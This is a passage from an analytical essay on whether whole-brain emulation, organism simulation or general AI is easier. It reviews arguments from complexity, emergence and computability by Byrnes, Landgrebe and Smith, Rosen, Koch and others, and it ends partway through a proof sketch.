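One example is how the brain controls the flow of a mother's milk. While she suckles her young, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. A designer who wanted the same effect could write a program that sends a pulse every few minutes. Researchers who tried to reproduce the pulses from the properties of single neurons needed decades, even though these cells are unusually easy to study and the researchers knew what pattern they had to produce. In the model that finally worked, in 2008, neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as receiving signals.

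An animal that feels ill a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food, but not if the illness comes within minutes or after several days. Two molecular changes in neurons of the insular cortex seem to explain the timing. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste, and one fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depends only on the last few seconds would not be able to make sense of the data.

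Byrnes adds that many receptors set off chains of reactions inside a cell that can change almost anything about it, including which genes are active, over almost any length of time. The thalamus also has an unusual kind of junction where three neurons meet instead of two, and one of them sends its output through a dendrite.

People who favor copying tend to assume that the brain has a few kinds of component arranged into a huge variety of circuits, so learning the components is less work than learning the circuits. Byrnes suspects that there are about as many kinds of component as kinds of circuit. He thinks the brain can have at most a few thousand distinct functional circuits, because about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify them as well as build the rest of the body. If there are also a few thousand kinds of odd component, copying loses its main advantage. The argument is rough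 because nobody has counted either, but the milk example shows that even one well-known component can take a very long time to understand.

His most general point is that when a simulation behaves differently from the animal, a modeller who doesn't know what a circuit is for can't tell which of the model's many omissions caused the difference.

One of the two possible replies in the roadmap is to simulate the brain in more detail. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that early emulations might include more detail than later ones, because people would not yet know what they could leave out. Gene activity appears at level 7, which is slightly more detailed than the range most of the workshop preferred, and by their figures it requires only ten times as much computation as level 6. Measurement is the harder problem, because someone would have to determine protein concentrations in every small segment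 of every neuron from dead tissue.

The other reply is to practise on small systems. Modellers could start with a piece of tissue whose behaviour they already know, such as a retina, and compare it with a model built from a scan. Later they could train a snail or an insect, scan it, and test whether the copy retained the training. This partly answers Byrnes, because errors are easier to find in a small system. But the retina test requires knowing what a retina does, and people know far less about most of the brain.

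Some people who want to copy a brain would do it without modeling its components. At a later workshop on emulation, one group proposed surrounding a mouse with cameras and sensors, then training a neural network to make a simulated mouse behave the same way. A network trained on people might be good enough for general AI. But a network trained this way would not be an emulation, because nothing would make its internal causes match those of the original.

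### What small nervous systems suggest

In *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, Stiefel and Daniel Brooks (2019) look at the nervous systems that should be easiest to copy. Biologists have studied two of them very thoroughly, the worm's and the cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters that Byrnes cited earlier, but still do not completely understand either. Stiefel and Brooks attribute this mainly to parameters that vary and change. Sandberg and Bostrom had named the same lobster neurons as a rare case where the models were almost as complex as the real neurons.

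In recordings from 99 lobsters under the same conditions, the neurons behind one rhythm always fired in the same order, but the speed varied about twofold between animals. The synapse strengths and neuron properties that produce such a rhythm can vary much more. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* simulated over 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying both, and found that widely different combinations gave almost identical activity.

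The circuit does not depend on a single exact set of values, which helps a copier in one way but also makes averaging risky. Suppose a rhythm needs two quantities whose product is 4. One animal has 1 and 4, another has 4 and 1, and both produce the rhythm. A modeller who averages them gets 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25, so the model fails even though every measurement was correct. A model that does produce the right rhythm may still have settings unlike those of any real animal, so it could behave differently from a real one when conditions change.

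The values also change over time. A research grant listed by Grantome describes "constant and rapid turnover" of ion channels and receptors in this circuit, along with chemical signals that alter how its neurons respond. A long-running copy would need both the values at the time of the scan and the rules that keep the circuit stable while its parts are replaced.

How much this matters depends on what the copy is for. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species from one that resembles a particular individual. The first kind would be enough for general AI, so any workable set of values would do, even one that no living person has. Someone who wants to preserve their own mind needs the second kind.

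Stiefel and Brooks also object that attempts to simulate whole mammalian brains typically lack a clear hypothesis, and that different levels of organisation in the brain call for different methods. Their third objection is that animal brains are closely adapted to the particular environments the animals live in. This seems less of a problem here, since the standard for general AI is itself human.

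The neuroscientist Eve Marder makes a similar complaint in Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures*. She thinks modelers should simplify, and that anyone who builds a model from the bottom up will have to make up so many details that it ends up "as complex as the biological system, but wrong". Hanson wants ems that can work, so he could accept a model that taught him nothing, but not one that was wrong. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* adds that Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project, which set out to simulate brain tissue in great detail, had no well-defined test of success. The roadmap does better, since an emulation could clearly fail its trained snail test.

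Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), who include a researcher from Blue Brain, argue that large simulations of neural networks are probably indispensable to brain research. They may well be right, but a simulation can be a good research tool without being a working copy, which this view requires.

### After AI sped up

Hanson's claim that brain emulation would come first depended on slow progress in AI. His estimate of two to four centuries for human-level AI is hard to defend after AI's recent gains in mathematics and puzzle-solving. One reader commented under his post that it had "aged badly". Faster progress in AI doesn't refute his separate claim that people could copy a brain. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. They expected human-level AI to remove some of the reasons for emulating a brain, and perhaps also to help people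 achieve it.

More recent supporters argue for emulation as insurance against a stall in AI progress. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024), written for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation, begins with a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected the effective computing power behind AI to grow about 100,000-fold in four years and then slow sharply in the early 2030s, once a single computing cluster cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Koene argues that if general AI has not arrived by then, it will need new ideas, which may have to come from the brain. He expected it to be clear within a few years whether AI would stall. The results of 2026 so far show no sign of a stall.

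The argument has also changed in that Koene hopes to gain understanding from the copy, whereas Hanson expected very little. Koene wants to emulate real circuits so that researchers can follow a single thought from beginning to end and learn how different parts of the brain combine their methods. Carboncopies reports that a group is preparing a heavily revised edition of the 2008 roadmap.

### From a brain to an organism

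Nearly all of this concerns brains. It applies to a whole organism only if a simple model of the body is enough, which Sandberg and Bostrom list among their assumptions. When they wrote, a model of the human body with 200 rigid bones already ran on an ordinary workstation. They estimated that a detailed simulation of about 600 muscles would need roughly 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a ten-thousandth of what the brain needs at level 4. For body chemistry, they counted 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change over a second or longer.

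The spinal cord is harder to replace with a standard model. It has only about 13.5 million neurons, but it learns, and it stores some of a person's control over their own body. An emulated brain attached to a standard cord might spend what felt like months almost paralysed while the two adapted to each other.

A body like this only has to give the brain sensations and something to move, so it does not need a working liver or cells that divide. Sandberg and Bostrom list "organism simulation" as a milestone on the way to emulation, but they mean a model of nervous control, the state of the body, and its surroundings, based on general data about the species. That would count as simulating an organism at a coarse level of detail. A researcher who wanted to know what a drug does to the liver would have to model the liver as well, and would again face the problem of unknown parts.

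## The view that general AI needs the complexity of a living thing

People who hold the third view think the complexity of living things is an obstacle to both goals. If intelligence depends on that complexity, AI builders can't leave it out the way the Wright brothers left out feathers, and anyone copying a brain would have to capture far more than its wiring diagram.

These people make three different claims, which are easy to confuse. Some say only that nobody can simulate a mind or an organism yet, because too much about it is unknown. Others say nobody ever will, because no adequate model exists or nobody can find one. A third group says that even a perfect simulation would lack something the original has, just as a simulated fire gives off no heat. More research could make the first claim out of date, but not the third, because the people who make it already grant that the simulation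 might be perfect.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a "not yet" argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (MIT Technology Review, October 2011). They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. According to The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Kurzweil thought technology advanced exponentially, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the current rate.

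Allen and Greaves thought a "complexity brake" would prevent this. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes their definition: the deeper people go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories have to become. With help from the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, their argument comes to roughly this:

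1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast computers.
2. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in neuroscience, and the complexity brake slows it down.
4. Duplicating a brain requires much the same understanding.
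5. Building an equivalent from scratch also requires knowing how human cognition works.
6. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

They supported the brake by pointing out that a computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job. On duplication, Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* gives their example of a bird, whose flight could not be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone, because the modeller would also need to know how the parts work together.

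In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, and argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen thought because it has to fit in the genome. He put the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression, with about half of that for the brain. The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this use of the genome a year earlier. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) answered that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves seem closer to the truth on this point, given how long it took researchers to model even the neurons that control the flow of milk.

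The argument depends mostly on the claim that building AI from scratch requires a prior understanding of cognition. That claim looks much weaker now that engineers have trained language models without any such theory. The complexity brake on neuroscience still looks real, as the slow progress on the worm suggests. But if engineers can build general AI without understanding cognition, the brake slows only the people simulating organisms, and much of the argument then supports the view that general AI is easier.

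The forecast could still come true, because 2045 is a long way off. Allen and Greaves also hedged it in a passage that *Existential risk from AI* quotes, where they allow that a singularity might come one day but expect it to be "a very long time coming". Allen died in 2018, before large language models were in wide use.

John Horgan argues more narrowly in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* that neuroscientists do not know what a brain simulation must include. He discusses an IBM model with about as many neurons as a cat's brain, and Henry Markram's more detailed Blue Brain. Neither had senses or a body, and their activity resembled that of a brain asleep or having an epileptic seizure. His argument is a good reason not to expect a simulated brain soon, but it affects AI only if AI has to simulate a brain.

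The roboticist Alan Winfield assumes that it does, in a loose sense. Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, treats any AI as a simulation of natural intelligence, and conjectures that simulating a complex system *x* always takes more energy than *x* itself uses:

e(sim(x)) > e(x)

He estimates that a simulated worm nervous system uses about 9 joules an hour, roughly 2,000 times as much as a real worm. The gap should widen as the simulation becomes more faithful, because in his experience each extra 1% of fidelity takes far more than 1% extra computing and programming. He also estimates the energy needed to evolve a human-level AI in a computer. Simulating and testing one network of human size might take 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is 10<sup>18</sup> joules). He multiplies this by a million to account for all the individuals, generations and failed attempts,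 and gets 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of the world's energy use at the 2010 rate.

Training a language model does not involve breeding and testing populations in this way, so that last figure has little bearing on today's AI. In Winfield's other example, the Go program AlphaGo used about 50,000 times as much energy as Lee Sedol in a two-hour match, but it beat him without simulating him.

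### Systems without an adequate model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, claim that general AI will never exist. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that it is impossible for mathematical reasons, and Landgrebe and Smith's second edition (2025) keeps the same core argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* condenses it to something like this:

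1. Building general AI requires software that emulates the system that produces human intelligence.
2. That system is a complex dynamic system.
3. Nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate it.
4. So general AI is impossible, at least on computers.

A complex system, in the sense used here, takes in energy, never settles down, has a boundary with its surroundings that keeps changing, and behaves chaotically. Simon (2023), in a review of the book, counts seven such features. On Simon's reading, general AI would need an adequate model of a system that has all seven, which could be the brain or the world the brain deals with.

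Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, emphasize non-ergodicity most. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as averaging many cases at once. They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble by the physicist Ole Peters, in which a fair coin multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, someone who started with $100 and won half the time has about 52 cents. The average over all possible players is about $13,000, because a few very lucky players pull it up.

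Landgrebe and Smith argue that what an AI learns from past cases may not help it with future ones. Training lowers a program's average error on its examples, but a low average guarantees similar results on new cases only if they come from the same distribution. In their view, human behaviour and its surroundings never stay within a fixed distribution, so no training data can be adequate.

The gamble supports their argument less than they would like, because it is non-ergodic and yet anyone can simulate it with a coin and two numbers. They acknowledge that real complex systems are not this simple, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model. A program without a guarantee may also still work well, and people have no guarantee that their experience will apply tomorrow either.

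One possible objection draws on David Deutsch's proposal that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that a modeller would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles. They argue that nobody can get such a model, not that the mind is non-physical or that a computer couldn't run the model if someone had it. But a modeller would need to include all those particles only if no coarser model of the brain would work, and Sandberg and Bostrom assume in their roadmap that one would.

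They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because the simulation would follow only one of many possible paths. This is true, but the original brain can't predict its environment either, and the person it belongs to is still intelligent.

### Whether "cannot" means "never"

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, gives the most detailed reply in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023). He distinguishes an "epistemic cannot", meaning that nobody currently knows a method, from a "logical cannot", meaning that no method could exist. The book claims that general AI is impossible in the logical sense and compares it to the halting problem, where Alan Turing proved that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. But Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the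 book, only evidence that existing methods fall short.

In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that success would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. The book also cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. He also points out that the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite describes such systems as algorithmic. The 2026 essay argues that people cannot obtain the models in practice, which is easier to defend, but it still concludes that no machine will ever achieve general AI. That conclusion depends on a forecast about all future mathematics.

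Rapaport's other objection matters more for comparing the two goals. He denies the argument's most important premise, that emulating the brain is the only way to build general AI. AI researchers want a system with abilities in the human range, and it does not have to reproduce any particular person's brain. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of mathematical proof, but people drive without it. Every useful model leaves things out, and sometimes the omissions help. For example, a hot-air balloon pilot would gain nothing from tracking the atoms in the gas.

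If Rapaport is right, Landgrebe and Smith have a better case against simulating organisms than against general AI, because a simulated organism does have to match an original, and the original is a complex system. But they accept that partial models of complex systems work, and give weather forecasting as an example. A partial model may be enough for a modeller who wants to know how a bacterium will respond to a drug.

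### What Landgrebe and Smith predicted

Their most testable prediction was about conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that nobody could program a machine to master human dialogue in full. They gave three reasons:

1. No known type of mathematical model fits dialogue. A speaker may suddenly return to something from much earlier, for instance, so the next remark does not depend only on the last one.
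2. Conversations vary as much as human culture does, so no amount of training data would be enough.
3. Much of what people mean goes unsaid, so a machine could not learn it from their words.

They expected most people talking to a machine to notice quickly that it was one. GPT-2, an early language model, had just answered 4.1% of the questions in one test correctly. They called it "magical thinking" to expect language ability to emerge once computers had enough storage and power. In their 2022 book, as Rapaport quotes it, they warned that a machine might respond to an urgent cry for help with a routine question and would keep failing to understand puns.

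Much of this now looks wrong. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is short, and the 2019 paper was about dialogue "in its full generality", which might include a friendship lasting years. But the paper also said that most people would rapidly notice they were talking to a machine, and these judges usually didn't.

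Landgrebe and Smith have given two answers. One is that the machines do not understand what they write. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that a machine can at best partially emulate a mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. Rapaport partly agrees, writing in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did give appropriate responses throughout a conversation, but without understanding them. However, this answer retreats somewhat from the 2019 argument, which was about behaviour. That argument held that general AI must be able to produce convincing dialogue and that no machine would do so.

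In the 2026 essay, they also argue that benchmark scores exaggerate what the models can do. They cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best models scored nearly 80%. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. When SWE-bench Pro came out in 2025, using code that was not public, leading models scored only about 23% on it, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems are also harder.

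The memorised solutions support Landgrebe and Smith's case. The flawed problems support it less clearly, because some of the tests rejected correct answers, which makes a model look worse than it is. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a bad test does not show that an ability is missing.

Landgrebe and Smith also make a new prediction: models will fail on tests that developers keep renewing and hold back from training. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles come fairly close to such a test, and the best score on them rose steeply within six months. AI companies may have trained on similar puzzles, so the rise does not refute the prediction, but Landgrebe and Smith would hardly have expected it.

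### Organisms that make themselves

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that computers cannot fully simulate even a simple organism. In *Life Itself* (1991), he started from the fact that a cell, unlike a car, makes its own machinery. Enzymes drive the cell's reactions, and the cell makes those enzymes using other enzymes that it also makes. Rosen called a system "closed to efficient causation" if it makes everything that drives its processes. The phrase draws on Aristotle's term for the cause that brings a thing about.

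In his formal version, *f* is a metabolism that turns food *a* into a product *b*. A repair process Φ uses *b* to replace *f* as it wears out, and β replaces Φ:

f(a) = b,  Φ(b) = f,  β(f) = Φ

Something then has to make β, and something else has to make that, and so on without end. Rosen stopped the regress by showing that under certain conditions *b* can do the job of β, so that everything has a maker inside the system. He then argued as follows:

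1. An organism is closed to efficient causation.
2. If a computer can run every model of a system, the system cannot have this closure.
3. So every organism has at least one model that no computer can run.

Critics have concentrated on the second premise. Rosen thought that trying to program such a loop would lead to a circular definition, but programmers routinely write functions that refer to themselves. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho (2006) concluded that some of Rosen's central notions were ill-defined and that his proof was wrong. A. H. Louie, Rosen's former student, defended the proof in 2007.

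Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart replied more constructively in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009) by writing Rosen's loop in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express anything a computer can compute. They left open whether life involves something beyond this loop that would be harder to compute.

Gabriel Piedrafita and colleagues (2010) went further and ran a model, in *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*. The modelled system has three interlocking cycles of reactions and makes every catalyst it uses. If the simulation starts with enough of one catalyst, the system makes the others and settles into a steady state, even though the catalysts keep breaking down. If it starts with too little, everything stops. The system can also recover from the sudden loss of a catalyst. A defender of Rosen could object that these catalysts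 are only numbers and did not build the computer that keeps them going. That is a fair point, but the defender would then be arguing that a simulation of such a system is not the system itself, rather than that the system cannot be simulated.

Johannes Jaeger, Anna Riedl and colleagues connect self-making to intelligence in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

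1. Before an agent can solve a problem in the open world, it has to work out what is relevant and turn a vague situation into a definite problem.
2. Organisms can do this because they make and maintain themselves, so some things matter to them.
3. No algorithm can completely capture this process.
4. So agency and cognition are not computational at heart.

The argument depends most on the third premise, and the word "completely" weakens that premise as an objection to general AI. A program might pick out what is relevant about as well as people do without capturing everything that happens when an organism does it. Jaeger and his co-authors also attribute this ability to bacteria, so the ability they mean is very different from what tests of general AI measure.

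*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), an earlier paper by Andrea Roli, Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, makes a clearer prediction. It argues that only organisms can discover and exploit new uses for an object, because nobody can list all the possible uses in advance. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of everyday objects, such as a rope and a pencil. The chatbots scored higher on average, though the best human answers matched or beat theirs. This is only partial evidence against the prediction, because suggesting a use is easier than exploiting one in the physical world. But it does show that a program can come up with an unusual use without having a complete list.

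Jaeger's answer to such results is the title of another 2024 paper, *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*. He argues that a program's goals come from the people who build and use it, and that genuine general AI is extremely unlikely within current methods. Someone who defines general AI by the work it can do would accept mimicry that did the work, but Jaeger would not, and no test score could settle that disagreement.

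### Simulated flights and simulated thoughts

*The modern phlogiston*, an article in The Conversation, argues that computers are the wrong tool for building a thinking machine, however good the model they run. It compares them to a flight simulator, in which a trainee pilot can fly from Melbourne to London and still step out in Melbourne. The author, an engineer and neuroscientist, proposes building artificial brain tissue that physically reproduces the brain's electrical signals and fields. He would build it first and work out the theory afterwards, as the Wright brothers did with the aeroplane.

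This argument assumes that thinking is like flying. Rapaport thinks it is more like processing information, where an emulation can be the real thing. A simulated calculator that adds 2 and 3 really does get 5. If a simulated mathematician proved a theorem, other mathematicians could check the proof and use it. The simulation might not be conscious, but this report's definition of general AI does not require consciousness.

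Even Landgrebe and Smith do not think a mind has to be made of living cells. In 2019 they accepted that anything with real intentions and the ability to modify itself might evolve to hold a convincing conversation, given enough time and pressure from its environment.

The objection is correct about organism simulation, but it matters little there. A simulated liver cannot clean anyone's blood, but a doctor who wants to know how a drug will affect a patient's liver needs only accurate numbers from the simulation.

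## Whether complexity and emergence rule out shortcuts

Allen and Greaves, Landgrebe and Smith, and Rosen all argued from the complexity of living things, but they did not all mean the same thing by complexity. Something can be complex because it takes a lot of information to describe, or because its parts can interact in a great many ways. A problem can be complex because every known method sometimes takes an impractical amount of time to solve it. A process can be complex because nobody can find out how it ends without following every step. These difficulties often affect someone simulating an organism quite differently from someone building an AI.

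### The length of the recipe

Kurzweil's argument from the size of the genome, which he later used against Allen, started a public quarrel with the biologist PZ Myers in August 2010. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each can take four forms and so needs 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits in total, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounded this up to 800 million. Because much of the genome is repetitive, he estimated that it could be compressed to 50 million bytes. He attributed half of that to the brain, which gave 25 million bytes, or by his estimate a million lines of code.

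Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, objected that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when to use them, not the brain's design. The brain develops as billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he thought would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. RHEB switches on one group of proteins involved in cell growth and has the opposite effect on another. Biologists learned this from experiments because they could not work it out from the sequence.

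Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive a brain from its genome. He said he only wanted to show that the brain's design is simpler than it seems to people who expect it to need trillions of lines of code. Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that the information at the start of a process does not limit the complexity of the result if the process keeps adding information. For example, counting the transistors in a computer chip does not measure the complexity of the operating systems and games that run on it.

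Kurzweil does have a sound principle on his side. If a process takes in nothing from outside and leaves nothing to chance, then a description of its starting point and rules is also a description of its result. Mathematicians define the Kolmogorov complexity of a thing, K, as the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a brain *x* that grows from a starting point *s* under rules *r*, with *e* standing for everything that comes in from outside, including chance events:

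K(x) ≤ K(s) + K(r) + K(e) + a small constant

Kurzweil's 25 million bytes cover only part of *s*, because a genome needs an egg cell to read it. The rules are the laws of physics and chemistry, which are short, but *e* can be enormous. Kurzweil tried to exclude *e* by limiting his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment, but *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, and the language areas need exposure to language.

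Kurzweil also argued that the brain's structure is repetitive. In the cerebellum, a module of four types of neuron recurs about ten billion times, and he counted about a billion copies of a more complicated module in the cortex. Myers accepted the repetition but said that each neuron is also unique, and that the differences matter. By a rough calculation, picking out one module among a billion takes about 30 bits, so listing just one connection from each cortical module to another would take 30 billion bits, or 3.75 billion bytes. That is 150 times Kurzweil's allowance for the whole brain. The genome can therefore only supply rules for growing connections, and chance and experience must determine the rest.

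Anyone copying a particular brain has to measure those connections, however short the genome is. An AI builder doesn't need any particular set of connections and can let training produce them. The program that trains a language model is much shorter than the text the model learns from or the parameters it ends up with. Kurzweil's argument is therefore a better reason to think a learning machine could have a simple design than to think a brain would be easy to simulate.

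The complete genome of the minimal cell JCVI-syn3A is known, but the cell is still hard to simulate. The genome has about 543,000 base pairs, which fit in about 136 kilobytes. Yet the functions of many of its genes are unknown, and modellers have to estimate many of its reaction rates. Those rates follow from the sequence and the laws of chemistry, but no one can reliably calculate them that way. Even with estimated rates, the spatial model that Thornburg and colleagues built runs far more slowly than the cell.

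A short recipe can still take a very long time to run, and it can be very hard to find. A program of a few lines can count to 2<sup>1000</sup>, but no computer would finish before the stars burned out. A common kind of encryption key is only 16 bytes long, but a computer testing 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second would take about 10 trillion years to try them all. There are about 10<sup>60,000,000</sup> possible programs that are 25 million bytes long, so nobody could find a design for a brain by trying them one by one.

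Evolution did not try every possible design, and neither do engineers. Both can accumulate small improvements, such as a slightly better eye or a slightly better language model. A code-breaker cannot, because a key with one wrong bit is as useless as a key with sixty. The difficulty of a search depends much more on whether small improvements can be detected than on the number of candidates. Engineers training a network can measure its loss after every step, whereas someone with an inaccurate model of a cell may know that it is wrong without knowing which of its rates to change.

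### How many ways the parts can interact

In *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012), Christof Koch, then chief scientist at the brain institute Paul Allen founded, responded to people who expected computers to simulate a whole human brain within a decade. He argued that living systems have huge numbers of very different parts, which affect each other over distances from nanometres to metres and times from microseconds to years. In his view, understanding such a system completely would require probing a large fraction of those interactions, by experiment or by computer.

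Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* gives Koch's figures. He used Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set of things into groups. Three proteins can be arranged in five ways: all separate, all together, or any of three pairs with one protein left out. Ten things can be arranged in 115,975 ways. The sending side of a single synapse has about 1,000 kinds of protein. The number of ways to arrange 2 million neurons, Koch's figure for the visual cortex, has more than nine million digits. He estimated that working through those arrangements would take about 10 million years, even if the technology kept improving in line with Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power.

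Koch's own answer was modularity. Engineers understand a circuit with a vast number of components because they group the components into modules and consider only how the modules affect each other. For example, ten parts have 115,975 possible arrangements. If the parts are split into two modules of five, each module has 52 arrangements and the two modules can be either separate or joined, which gives 52 + 52 + 2 = 106 cases.

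Grouping parts into modules reduces the number of interactions to calculate only if the parts inside one module affect the other module as a unit. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, who wrote the Scientific American article, thought the brain was probably modular but that nobody could yet say exactly what its modules were. They might also change from moment to moment. He still found mapping modules much more realistic than calculating every interaction.

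Koch's count also makes simulation look harder than it is, because a simulator doesn't have to test every arrangement. Astronomers learned how any two bodies attract each other, and a computer can use that to work out what eight planets do together, without a separate experiment for each possible grouping. Biology has no single law like gravity, so the modeller has to learn many different interactions, but most possible interactions do not happen. The 7,765 kinds of molecule and intermediate in the minimal-cell model could form about 30 million pairs, but the model has just over 7,200 reactions. It may leave out real reactions that nobody has discovered, but even ten times as many reactions would be a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

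An artificial network also has billions of parts that affect each other, but its builders avoid the problem differently, by adjusting every parameter at once in each training step instead of studying the groupings. Each step takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. Biologists have no equivalent for a living animal. They can change many genes in one experiment, but they still have to grow the cells, measure them, and separate the effects afterwards.

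### Worst cases

Computer scientists define difficulty more exactly. They usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps needs a million, while one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", however long that evidence took to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for every case of it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method that works for every case, though nobody has proved it.

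A simplified form of protein folding is NP-hard. It treats a protein as a string of beads on a grid, some of which avoid water. The task is to bend the string, without crossing it, so that as many water-avoiding beads as possible become neighbours. For example, if only the two end beads of a four-bead string avoid water, bending the string into a square makes them neighbours. Longer strings are much harder. On a flat grid, a string of 100 beads has over 10<sup>47</sup> possible paths, counting those that cross themselves. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that the problem is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved it for a flat one.

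Yet many real proteins fold in a second or less. This is probably partly because evolution has favoured sequences that fold easily, and partly because some proteins settle into a shape that is good enough but not the best possible. If most computer scientists are right, NP-hardness means that no fast method works for every possible sequence, but living things use only a tiny fraction of possible proteins, and AlphaFold learned from that fraction. The proofs also don't rule out simulating the folding itself, because if a protein would get stuck in nature, an accurate simulation should get stuck too.

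The same thing has happened in AI. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest about a network with three artificial neurons, two of them feeding the third. Given a set of examples, it is NP-hard to decide whether any choice of weights would make this network classify all of them correctly. Engineers can now train networks with billions of weights, partly because they don't insist on the smallest network that could do the job and they accept some errors.

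Human thinking also has to avoid the worst cases. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes what cognitive scientists call the Tractable Cognition thesis. People have limited time and limited brains, so a theory of thinking cannot be right if it implies that a thought would take millions of years or need more particles than the universe contains. If the thesis is correct, a program that thinks as people do could run in a reasonable time, but it would still have to be found.

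### A proof about learning from people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that using machine learning to find a program that behaves like a person is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also assume that a suitable program exists.

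Her program does not have to be good. Let *s* be a situation, *B*<sub>*s*</sub> the set of things a person might do in it, and *B* the set of all possible behaviours. The program *A* has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the score from choosing behaviours at random, and *n* is the length of a situation's description. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of *n*. So the program only has to do slightly better than chance, and Dr. Ingenia only has to find it some of the time.

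The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone provides examples of questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program gets every answer right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this is intractable, given standard assumptions. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue as follows:

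1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that always works.
2. Give it examples from the puzzle instead of examples of human behaviour.
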